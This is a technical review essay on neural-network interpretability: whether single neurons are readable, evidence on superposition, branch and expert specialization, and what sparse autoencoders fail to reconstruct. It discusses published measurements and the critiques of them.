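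Cammarata now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese technology journalist 高允毅 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team made new pictures of what the neuron responds to, using settings that kept the process closer to how real photographs activate the network. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate the neuron, while balls, wheels and other round things suppress it. On this account, the whiskers and fur in the old pictures came from the visualization method, because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that a search for a strongly activating picture tended to drift towards them.

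So the neuron may have represented a single concept all along, one that researchers hadn't thought of. Flames and fireboats are decent evidence for this, because nobody would predict them from "cats and cars". But a handful of pictures can't show how often the V-shape account is right. To measure that, someone would have to predict which of several hundred new photographs will activate the neuron, then count the mistakes.

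The car circuit matters more, since it was the original evidence for superposition. Olah and colleagues had seen a clean car signal spread into a set of dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Suppose one neuron's activation is $d + c$, where $d$ is the amount of dog in the picture and $c$ the amount of car, and another's is just $d$. A later neuron with weights 1 and −1 would receive $c$, the clean car signal. Cammarata reports that no later neuron combines the dog neurons this way. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

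高允毅 reports that the "dog" neurons actually detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both the front of a car and a dog's face fit this description, and the signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. The team found this by tracing gradients and cutting connections with the help of AI agents. If nothing in the network reads a hidden car code, the old interpretation of this circuit is wrong, however plausible it looked. Other researchers can check this because InceptionV1's weights are public.

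### Room to spare and no room at all

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had looked interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to the weak tools of the time and to the architecture, which made late layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new last layer, 99–100% of the neurons are easily interpretable, and readers can browse the network to see whether they agree.

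The legible network shows that illegible late layers are avoidable, which is important, but it isn't the network where the puzzle arose, so it doesn't directly show what was happening there. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. They were broadening to respond to what he considers reasonable, related features.

If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, giving them fewer should produce more of it. 高允毅 describes an extreme test of this, in which Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the model from scratch. Instead, each of the ten neurons was interpretable and covered more. One handled curves and rings that ten separate curve detectors had previously divided up by angle.

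This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy model, superposition occurs only when features are sparse, and curves appear in most photographs. Shrinking a late layer, where a feature might be something as rare as a fire engine, would be a better test. Cammarata's other evidence comes closer to that. He trained versions of his improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a smaller version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger one would have separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, car neurons in a small network should also respond to things unrelated to cars, and he says he didn't find this.

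### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many neurons still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of them by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern, extends to something related, and then extends again from there. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. The idea first appeared in 2021, in a subsection of a paper on image models that Cammarata worked on, but he hadn't yet watched neurons extend this way during training.

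Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, almost any two things can share one if they rarely occur together, so a researcher learns almost nothing from the pairing. Under recursive generalization, a chain of links should connect the two things.

People are good at inventing chains, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. In 高允毅's illustration, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things, a dog in a flower field and finally broccoli. With links this loose, it's hard to imagine two concepts that couldn't share a neuron. Looking at timing makes the hypothesis much easier to test. The neuron should respond to "diy" earlier in training than to "do it yourself", and copies of the model saved during training would show whether it did. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has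 looked, but that is one researcher's report and nobody has yet published a count.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B do one main thing, many with minor variations on it. About 7% do two related things, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how far into the weak activations one looks. He says he kept a number in the essay mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

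One of his examples is a neuron for the Titanic. Its weak activations include other voyages and steam engines, which a strict rater might count as separate jobs. An automated tool also reported some unrelated jobs, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave their median neuron 0 out of 14, and some of the gap between that score and Cammarata's 90% must come from differences in models, tools and thresholds. Nobody has scored both sets of neurons in the same way.

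### Measuring a modern model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks called experts. Because Cammarata's audits used a different model, the paper can support the general idea but can't confirm the 90% figure.

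The team first asked how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss were 2.0 in natural-log units, a 2.9% rise would mean it typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability than before. The weak activations therefore do contribute, but each one only slightly.

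To find out what a neuron does, the team traced which earlier parts of the network drive it and which later parts use its output. They repeated this on different texts and grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. This is a better way to count a neuron's jobs than judging whether text snippets look related, because it relies on how the network uses the neuron. The team also included baselines with random directions, an important control because people readily find meaning in arbitrary directions.

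AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Task for a model that has only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron fires in a passage or whether the passage is random text | 95% correct |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, after ablating it | Recovers 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair |
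| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag almost 5,000, so only about 2% of its positive answers would be right. The last row of the table is much better evidence, because someone who writes a record-breaking input from a description has used it to predict something about the neuron that wasn't in the data.

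The descriptions are most accurate when a neuron's activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also when neurons exert most of their influence. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Early researchers all studied what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output once it has fired. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds support for the word "John" both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by its inputs, which mix hacking and scripture, and its existing automated description doesn't mention John, but it has a single,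 consistent effect on the output.

A neuron always adds the same vector or its opposite. If it served both cats and cars, we would expect it to add a bit of both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured these contributions with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present in a model's vectors partway through the network. The lens relies on an average over many token positions. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some of these positions contribute gradients so noisy that they corrupt the average. The 1% estimate therefore depends on how accurate the lens is.

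Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Neurons in disguise

If neurons are so readable, what had researchers been finding with learned dictionaries? Many researchers now trace circuits with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs its input vector, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Both use only a few entries at a time from a large learned dictionary. Like a neuron, each entry has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output.

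In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for dictionary entries that closely match a single neuron in both directions. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, matching entries accounted for over half of all activations despite being a small part of the dictionary. The share grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 57.9% of late-layer activations in the 1-billion-parameter version to 82.8% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Early layers had hardly any matches.

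A typical matching transcoder entry fired only about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. The transcoder seems to have learned a cleaner version of the neuron that leaves out its weaker activations. This fits the paper's own comparison, in which neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder entries on their strongest activations and noticeably less so over their full range.

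Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and suggest that entries that match neurons may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn. Their results only partly support this. When they trained transcoders with 32,000 entries from different random starts, about 9,800 entries reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million entries, the largest size, 22,000 reappeared and about half of them did not match neurons (10,500 did).

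Transcoders also find things that neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best unit of each kind and checked whether its strongest activation was on the phrase. This was true for 75.6% of the phrases when the unit was a transcoder entry and for almost none when it was a neuron. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. However, neurons made a better replacement for the original MLP. Keeping only the strongest neurons worked badly until the researchers trained a single linear correction, after which the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the activations more accurately, so some of what they capture apparently makes little difference to what the model does.

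### The case against

One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in the history of science. Others were more critical, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

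Potts's complaint was fair in October, at least for the language-model claims, but it fits the November measurements less well. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer. It isn't obvious how to measure a percentage of understanding, so 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing". But he and Cammarata are talking about different quantities, and both could be right. A researcher might have an accurate label for each of the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit and still be unable to say how they jointly produce "does", because that depends on the thousands of connections between them.

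The number of neurons that matter also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the count needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happens in the other three families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though the increase is only 1.4-fold in Granite.

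At a minute per neuron, reading the 286,000 neurons that contribute to a single token would take more than two working years. AI agents can do this kind of reading, so the labour may not be an obstacle for long. The post's title is still too strong. Cammarata claims that individual neurons make sense, which can be true even if there are a great many of them to read. The neuron counts affect how long a full explanation would be, which is closer to Hilton's concern.

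inneratom-ai make a more direct criticism of the companion paper's sparsity figure. That figure leaves out the shared expert, a block that processes every token and that the paper's authors left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, compared with the reported 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough. The model is still sparse by any of these measures, just less dramatically so.

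In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of text. The writer points out that people wanted interpretability to help them anticipate surprising behaviour in new situations, where an explanation that works on ordinary documents may not help. At a minimum, the explanation must tell us more than we would learn from reading the prompt. The post lists inputs that would make a harder test, including patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, gibberish, system prompts, and "jailbreaks" that trick a model into ignoring its rules. This criticism seems right to me given the evidence so far, because the pruning results are averages over text, and a 2.9% average rise in loss could hide serious damage on a rare kind of input.

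Many neurons may look clean because they track words. The "John" neuron does one thing only in that both of its uses end in the same four letters, and we learn little from this about how the model represents hackers or apostles. Measures of selectivity can reward the same property. inneratom-ai counted how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations land on, so a neuron that only recognised one word would get a perfect score. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group hasn't yet checked this in the companion paper's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

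Older evidence from image models also counts against the idea that single neurons are readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in the early image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete and less interpretable account of the network. Cammarata could reasonably reply that AlexNet is the sort of old architecture he would expect to be messy. But that reply also limits his conclusion, because a future architecture could make neurons messy again.

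### What is left of superposition

The belief that neurons are useless for tracing circuits is the one most clearly overturned. It rested partly on a comparison that used the wrong coordinates. Arora and colleagues corrected this with published measurements, which Shabalin and Piotrowski have since built on. The two famous examples from InceptionV1 are also in serious doubt. One of the people who first presented them has since offered rival explanations, so the burden of proof is on anyone who still wants to use them as evidence for superposition.

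The superposition hypothesis may still be true, even though it has lost its best-known examples. The toy models still show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and the new work on language models mostly concerns neurons inside the MLP, not the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write into a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. If most of those neurons write distinct, readable concepts, the stream has to hold those concepts in superposition. Readable neurons would then be some of the best evidence yet for superposition, though in the residual stream rather than in the neurons, where researchers first looked for it.

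## Why related neurons gather in the same branch

Accurate labels for every neuron would still make a very long list. A network would be easier to understand if its neurons formed larger groups with recognisable functions, as an animal's cells form organs, and in some image classifiers they do. Chelsea Voss and colleagues described the pattern in *Branch Specialization* (2021), but had only a hypothesis about its cause.

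A branch is a sequence of layers that runs in parallel with others and gets no information from them until their outputs come together. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that arguably started the deep learning boom, had two branches in its first two layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, the designers noticed an odd split that nobody had specified. One branch had learned black-and-white Gabor filters, which detect stripes and edges at particular angles, and the other had learned detectors for broad areas of colour.

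InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, has nine blocks of four branches each. The branches differ in filter size, so a neuron in a 5×5 branch takes in a larger patch of the previous layer than one in a 1×1 or 3×3 branch. In the layer mixed3b, Voss and colleagues counted 30 neurons for curves and related shapes such as circles and spirals, all in the 5×5 branch. In the layer before it, mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white were in the 5×5 branch.

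### Could it be luck?

The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, or one fifth. If each curve neuron had landed in a random place, the chance of all 30 ending up in that branch would be about

$$\left(\tfrac{96}{480}\right)^{30} = \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-21}$$

The exact figure is lower, because each curve neuron in the branch leaves one fewer place for the rest. Multiplying 96/480 by 95/479 and so on down to 67/451 gives about 1.7 × 10⁻²³. For the nine colour neurons in mixed3a, where the branch has 32 of 256 neurons, the simpler calculation, which ignores this effect, gives (1/8)⁹, or about one in 134 million.

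Voss and colleagues chose the curve family after looking at the network, which makes any coincidence seem more surprising than it is. But even if they had chosen the most striking of a million possible groupings, the odds of it arising by chance would be around one in 10¹⁵. A better objection is that the 30 neurons aren't independent. If they formed five families whose members always stayed together, the chance would be (1/5)⁵, or one in 3,125. That is still small, and we would then have to explain why families stay together. So we can use the calculation to rule out random placement, but not to identify the cause.

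Filter size is an obvious possible explanation, since a curve is easier to recognise in a larger patch, but there is a decent argument that it isn't the only one. Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features, yet the 5×5 branch has no curve neurons in mixed3a and no colour neurons in mixed3b. AlexNet is clearer evidence because its two halves had the same design.

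The AlexNet division also reappeared when the researchers retrained the network, when they split the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They had only anecdotal evidence for curve branches. In AlexNet's later layers, they saw dozens of small clusters but couldn't be confident that these weren't noise.

In a commentary published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes were struck that the branches specialized without branch-specific rules. Many of their colleagues would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism. The brain has comparable divisions, such as separate visual pathways for identifying objects and locating them, but the causes may not be the same. Voss and colleagues said they were unsure how useful the comparison was.

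### A head start that grows

The proposed cause is a feedback loop during training. Training adjusts the two halves of a branch to each other, so that the first half supplies what the second half uses.

Training can widen a small initial difference between two branches. Let *a* be how strongly the first half of a branch detects colour, and *b* how strongly the second half relies on that signal, so that the branch contributes *ab* to the network's answer. The slope of *ab* with respect to either number equals the other number. Suppose one branch happens to start with both numbers at 0.3 and the other with both at 0.1. Whenever more colour information would help, training raises the first branch's numbers three times as fast, and the gap widens.

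If this is right, identical branches should specialize, and their random starting weights should determine what each one specializes in. Branches that exchange information at every layer should specialize less. The loop should not help a branch with only one layer, since it has no earlier and later halves.

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop submission from the Kreiman lab, a neuroscience group at Harvard, tested the first of these in a small network trained to estimate two properties of striped patches. After training, the researchers switched off one branch at a time. When the network had two identical branches and estimated the stripes' angle and size, its average error on angle was 0.008 intact, 0.050 with one branch alone, 0.272 with the other alone, and 0.338 with both off. The branches had mostly specialized, as the loop predicts.

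When the branches differed, their specialisations were no longer random. The team paired a convolutional branch, which is good at finding edges, with a fully connected one, which is better suited to averaging. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch specialised in angle and the fully connected branch in average colour. This makes it more plausible that filter size influenced which branch InceptionV1's curve detectors formed in, even if it didn't cause them to group together.

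The team also weakened specialization by training the network on one task for ten passes through the data before switching to the other. Both branches then contributed to both tasks. But the intact network's error on angle was about 13 times higher than when the tasks alternated every pass, so the branches may have overlapped partly because the network had learned poorly.

A different mechanism comes from Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*. They studied identical branches whose outputs $v_k$ simply add up to the network's output $f$. The slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights $\theta_k$ of one branch is then a product:

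$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The second factor is the same for every branch and depends only on how wrong the whole network is. Once any branch handles an example well, this factor is close to zero, so the other branches get almost no training signal to learn the same thing. In one toy problem, the number of active branches stayed nearly constant as the researchers added branches, and the extra ones produced almost no output.

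This happened even when each branch was a single neuron, so branches can divide up work without the feedback loop that Voss and colleagues proposed. But Brokman and Gilboa's mechanism only explains why two branches don't duplicate a job, not why 30 curve neurons with slightly different jobs end up together in one branch. The feedback loop is still the better candidate for explaining that, though no one has tested it directly in InceptionV1.

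### A leakier division

Voss and colleagues counted neurons, while Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked at SAE latents, each of which can draw on neurons in several branches. Gorton first trained an SAE on a single branch, assuming that each feature would stay within one, but found that this was often wrong. In an SAE trained on all of mixed3b, curve latents were among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many others were spread across branches.

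*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to five later layers. In most of them, the 5×5 branch had many animal features, at first for animals in particular poses and later for particular species. In one layer, animal latents had roughly half their weight in this small branch. These are selected examples, and Bozoukov still calls specialization in the later layers an enigma.

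If same-sized branches do similar jobs in successive layers, the simplest version of the feedback loop doesn't easily explain why. InceptionV1's branches merge at the end of each block, so a later 5×5 branch can draw on every earlier branch equally easily. Filter size would be a more natural explanation. Retraining the network with the filter sizes swapped between branches would help distinguish the two explanations.

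A branch's label is a useful hint about where to look, but someone trying to understand the network still has to examine the individual neurons. The label "curve branch" fits only 30 of the 96 neurons in mixed3b's 5×5 branch. Many of the others detect boundaries, eyes or fur, often using the same parts as the curve neurons.

### Branches that nobody built

Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only expose a division that ordinary networks already contain. To check, they applied singular value decomposition, a way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the sizes of the weights between InceptionV1's first two layers, which have no branches. The largest difference in how neurons connected was between colour and black and white, as in AlexNet. The second seemed to be between fine and coarse detail. This suggested that a network with four branches would divide along both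 lines, and a small four-branch model they built did, although they tested the prediction on only that one model.

Other researchers looked for hidden groups across whole networks. Following up *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated neurons as points joined by lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. They divided the points into groups $X_i$ and scored the division:

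$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_i \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W$ is the total weight of the lines leaving a group, and vol is the total weight of the lines attached to its neurons, counting internal lines twice. A lower score means the groups are more cleanly separated. For example, if two groups each have internal lines of total weight 9, and the lines between them have total weight 2, the score is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If shuffling the weights leaves 5 inside each group and 10 between them, the score rises to 1.0.

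Six large image classifiers were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on the training method. In one experiment, some networks had to recognise two different pictures side by side and add their labels. Relative to shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks shown two pictures of the same class. This fits the idea that independent computations produce separate groups of neurons.

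A tightly connected group needn't have a single job, though. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that "module" means something different in graph theory than in engineering. A better test is to damage a group and see what stops working. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, it identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. These sets overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

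Similar divisions seem to recur across language models, and the researchers' checks suggest that shared vocabulary isn't the only reason. But groups only count as branches if they work in isolation from each other, and overlap doesn't show that they do. The researchers also chose the four domains in advance, based on what is known about the brain. When analysts choose the number of groups, their choice can change the result. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), a division into ten modules included one for programming, which split into several in a division into twenty.

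Some groups may not show up in individual neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on unrelated tasks and tried to disable each task separately. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave a separation score of 0.00 for two tasks that share no computation. When they rotated the axes of the activation space and removed sets of directions instead, the score was 0.37. A network could therefore contain branches even if every neuron serves both tasks, but finding them would require a method that searches for them.

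Training can also produce something close to a branch even when the architecture has no branches. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained plain networks on synthetic data with 25 clusters, each following its own rule. Depending on the activation function, between 16% and 78% of the active neurons lined up with a single cluster. Real data rarely comes in such well-separated clusters.

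### What experts specialize in

Designers of image classifiers had largely stopped using explicit branches by 2021, but branches have since returned in mixture-of-experts language models, where each expert is a branch. *MoE Lens* (2026) traces expert specialization back to AlexNet and InceptionV1. But a mixture-of-experts router sends experts different inputs, whereas all of InceptionV1's branches receive the same ones.

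Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also report that single neurons in experts identify concepts better than neurons in ordinary models. But they tested expert neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, and reported the best expert for each concept, which gave the models with experts many more chances to do well.

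The first of these problems could be serious, because a neuron that responds to all plural nouns would look like a specialist in "functions" and "classes" if the router sent it only computer code. inneratom-ai traced much of the selectivity in two models to this sorting. It replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before.

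The result covers only neurons in two models, so it doesn't settle whether whole experts specialize. If a router consistently sends code to one expert and poetry to another, those experts are specialized even if the neurons inside them are ordinary.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain where this sorting comes from. A router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get a score for each expert, so for any two tokens

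$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

Tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, and usually go to the same experts. Specialization then follows from how the rest of the model arranges its vectors, so explaining it is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement. In one study, when different models answered the same question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. This is evidence against a universal division of labour among experts.

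The newest measurements find more order. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, published in November, trained SAEs on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before the activation function, latent $i$ has the value

$$b_i + \sum_j g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j)$$

where $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is the router's weight for it and $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction. Each expert's contribution can be read off exactly. An expert with a router weight of 0.2 and a match of 10 contributes 2.0, while one with twice the weight and a match of 0.5 contributes only 0.2. Earlier studies that counted how often the router chose an expert would have missed this.

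Depending on the layer, between 85% and 93% of latents were each dominated by one or two experts, and most pairs of experts had almost no latents in common. In the layer the team interpreted, one expert handled Java and another handled code for web pages. This is the best evidence so far that experts divide subjects finely. Still, each SAE had about a million latents, and very narrow latents may follow the router's choices only because each fires in so few contexts.

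Specialized experts aren't necessarily useful on their own. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to a subject, and the model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. They then trained a model in which all tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Its accuracy fell by only about 1 point in the same test. Its experts grouped by subject, while the standard model's grouped by things like prepositions and punctuation. How experts divide the work therefore depends partly on the training rules, which may be one reason studies of different models disagree.

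### Hard or neglected?

People noticed branch specialization in 2012, but it was first named and given a real hypothesis in a 2021 article. It is still unresolved. A search of preprints found only three direct follow-ups to that article, by Brokman and Gilboa, by Gorton, and by Bozoukov. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a single search misses papers that use other terms, such as "modularity". A citation count would be better evidence, but no reliable one turned up.

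The follow-ups suggest that few people worked on the question. Gorton and Bozoukov each published alone, and Gorton's results on branches are in an appendix. The Kreiman lab's study was a short workshop submission that left the feedback loop for future work. None of these describes a serious but failed attempt to explain InceptionV1's branches, and the two studies of small networks made progress quickly.

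The broader question of how large models divide up their work looks hard. Many researchers study it, partly because companies want cheaper models, and they still disagree about what an expert does. The original puzzle seems to be unsolved mostly because it has been neglected. InceptionV1 is small by current standards, and Cammarata has already retrained versions of it for other reasons. A small team could readily swap its filter sizes, or save copies during training to see whether early and late curve features develop together.

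## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

AlexNet's designers could see the split between its branches in 2012, but nobody could have noticed the next puzzle, which concerns what sparse autoencoders (SAEs) miss, until SAEs worked reasonably well on real language models. By 2024 they did, so researchers could subtract an SAE's reconstruction from the original activation and study what remained, which had a surprising amount of structure.

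### Two kinds of dark matter

In *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, Olah (2024) worried about features that SAEs never find. Anthropic had just found about 13 million features in Claude, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in those neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, Claude may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion.

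Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first. Better telescopes would show fainter ones, but most features might be too rare for researchers ever to find. For example, OpenAI trained its largest sparse autoencoder of 2024 on 40 billion tokens, and a hypothetical feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times.

Three months later, Engels and colleagues used "dark matter" to mean reconstruction error instead. The two problems overlap, since a missing feature leaves an error whenever it is active. But missing a single very rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error, so a good reconstruction score can't show that the SAE found the coffee shops. An SAE with an entry for every feature would still make errors if it got their strengths wrong.

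### Taking the error apart

Engels and colleagues studied several hundred public SAEs, most from Gemma Scope, a collection Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. They asked whether they could predict an SAE's error from its input activation $x$. They wrote the error as $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ and looked for the matrix $B$ that made $Bx$ as close as possible to $e(x)$.

A linear function of the activation should predict the error well when the error comes from features that the dictionary lacks. If activations have two coordinates and the dictionary covers only the first, the autoencoder reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 4). The function that sets the first coordinate to zero and copies the second is linear, and it predicts the error perfectly.

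Errors that the SAE itself introduces can be harder to predict. Some SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a feature of strength 0.9 leaves an error of 0.9 and a feature of strength 1.1 leaves none, so the error is not a linear function of the feature's strength.

The predictions worked much better than one would expect. A linear rule typically explained about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. In one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, a linear rule explained 86% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Simpler predictors, such as the current token, did much worse except in the first few layers.

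The error SAEs leave is not explained by shrinkage alone. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if the error were only a scaled-down copy of the activation, the two would point in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

The team then looked at how the error changes with the number of latents, $W$. They compared SAEs with about 60 active latents per token and dictionaries from 16,000 to a million entries. For that middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

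$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The second term roughly halves each time the dictionary grows tenfold. The non-linear error, meaning whatever remains after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction, stayed at about 0.122 whatever the dictionary's size. The linear error therefore has a part that shrinks, which the team attributes to absent features that larger dictionaries eventually learn, and a part that doesn't. The curve gives the following breakdown, in percent of the variance:

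| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Non-linear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 25.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| 10,000,000 (extrapolated) | 1.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.6 |

If the floor is real, no dictionary of this kind could explain more than about 81% of the variance at this sparsity. Even reducing the unexplained variance to 19% would take around 850 million latents. A real floor would mean either that the activations contain something a short sum of dictionary entries can't express, or that the training method always introduces some error.

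The floor is an extrapolation, though. Data that cover a 60-fold range of sizes can't show what would happen with a billion latents, and in some other layers the non-linear error did fall a bit as dictionaries grew. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had already found a similar floor at OpenAI. They hadn't expected one, but their curves for GPT-4 fitted much better when they included it. Their floor depends on the number of active latents, $k$:

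$$\text{floor}(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

This gives 0.188 for 64 active latents and 0.177 for 128. The first figure is close to the 0.186 for Gemma, although the teams scaled their activations differently and some of the agreement may be luck. Doubling the number of active latents lowers the floor by only about 6%, so researchers gain little by accepting less sparse explanations, at least while $k$ is small.

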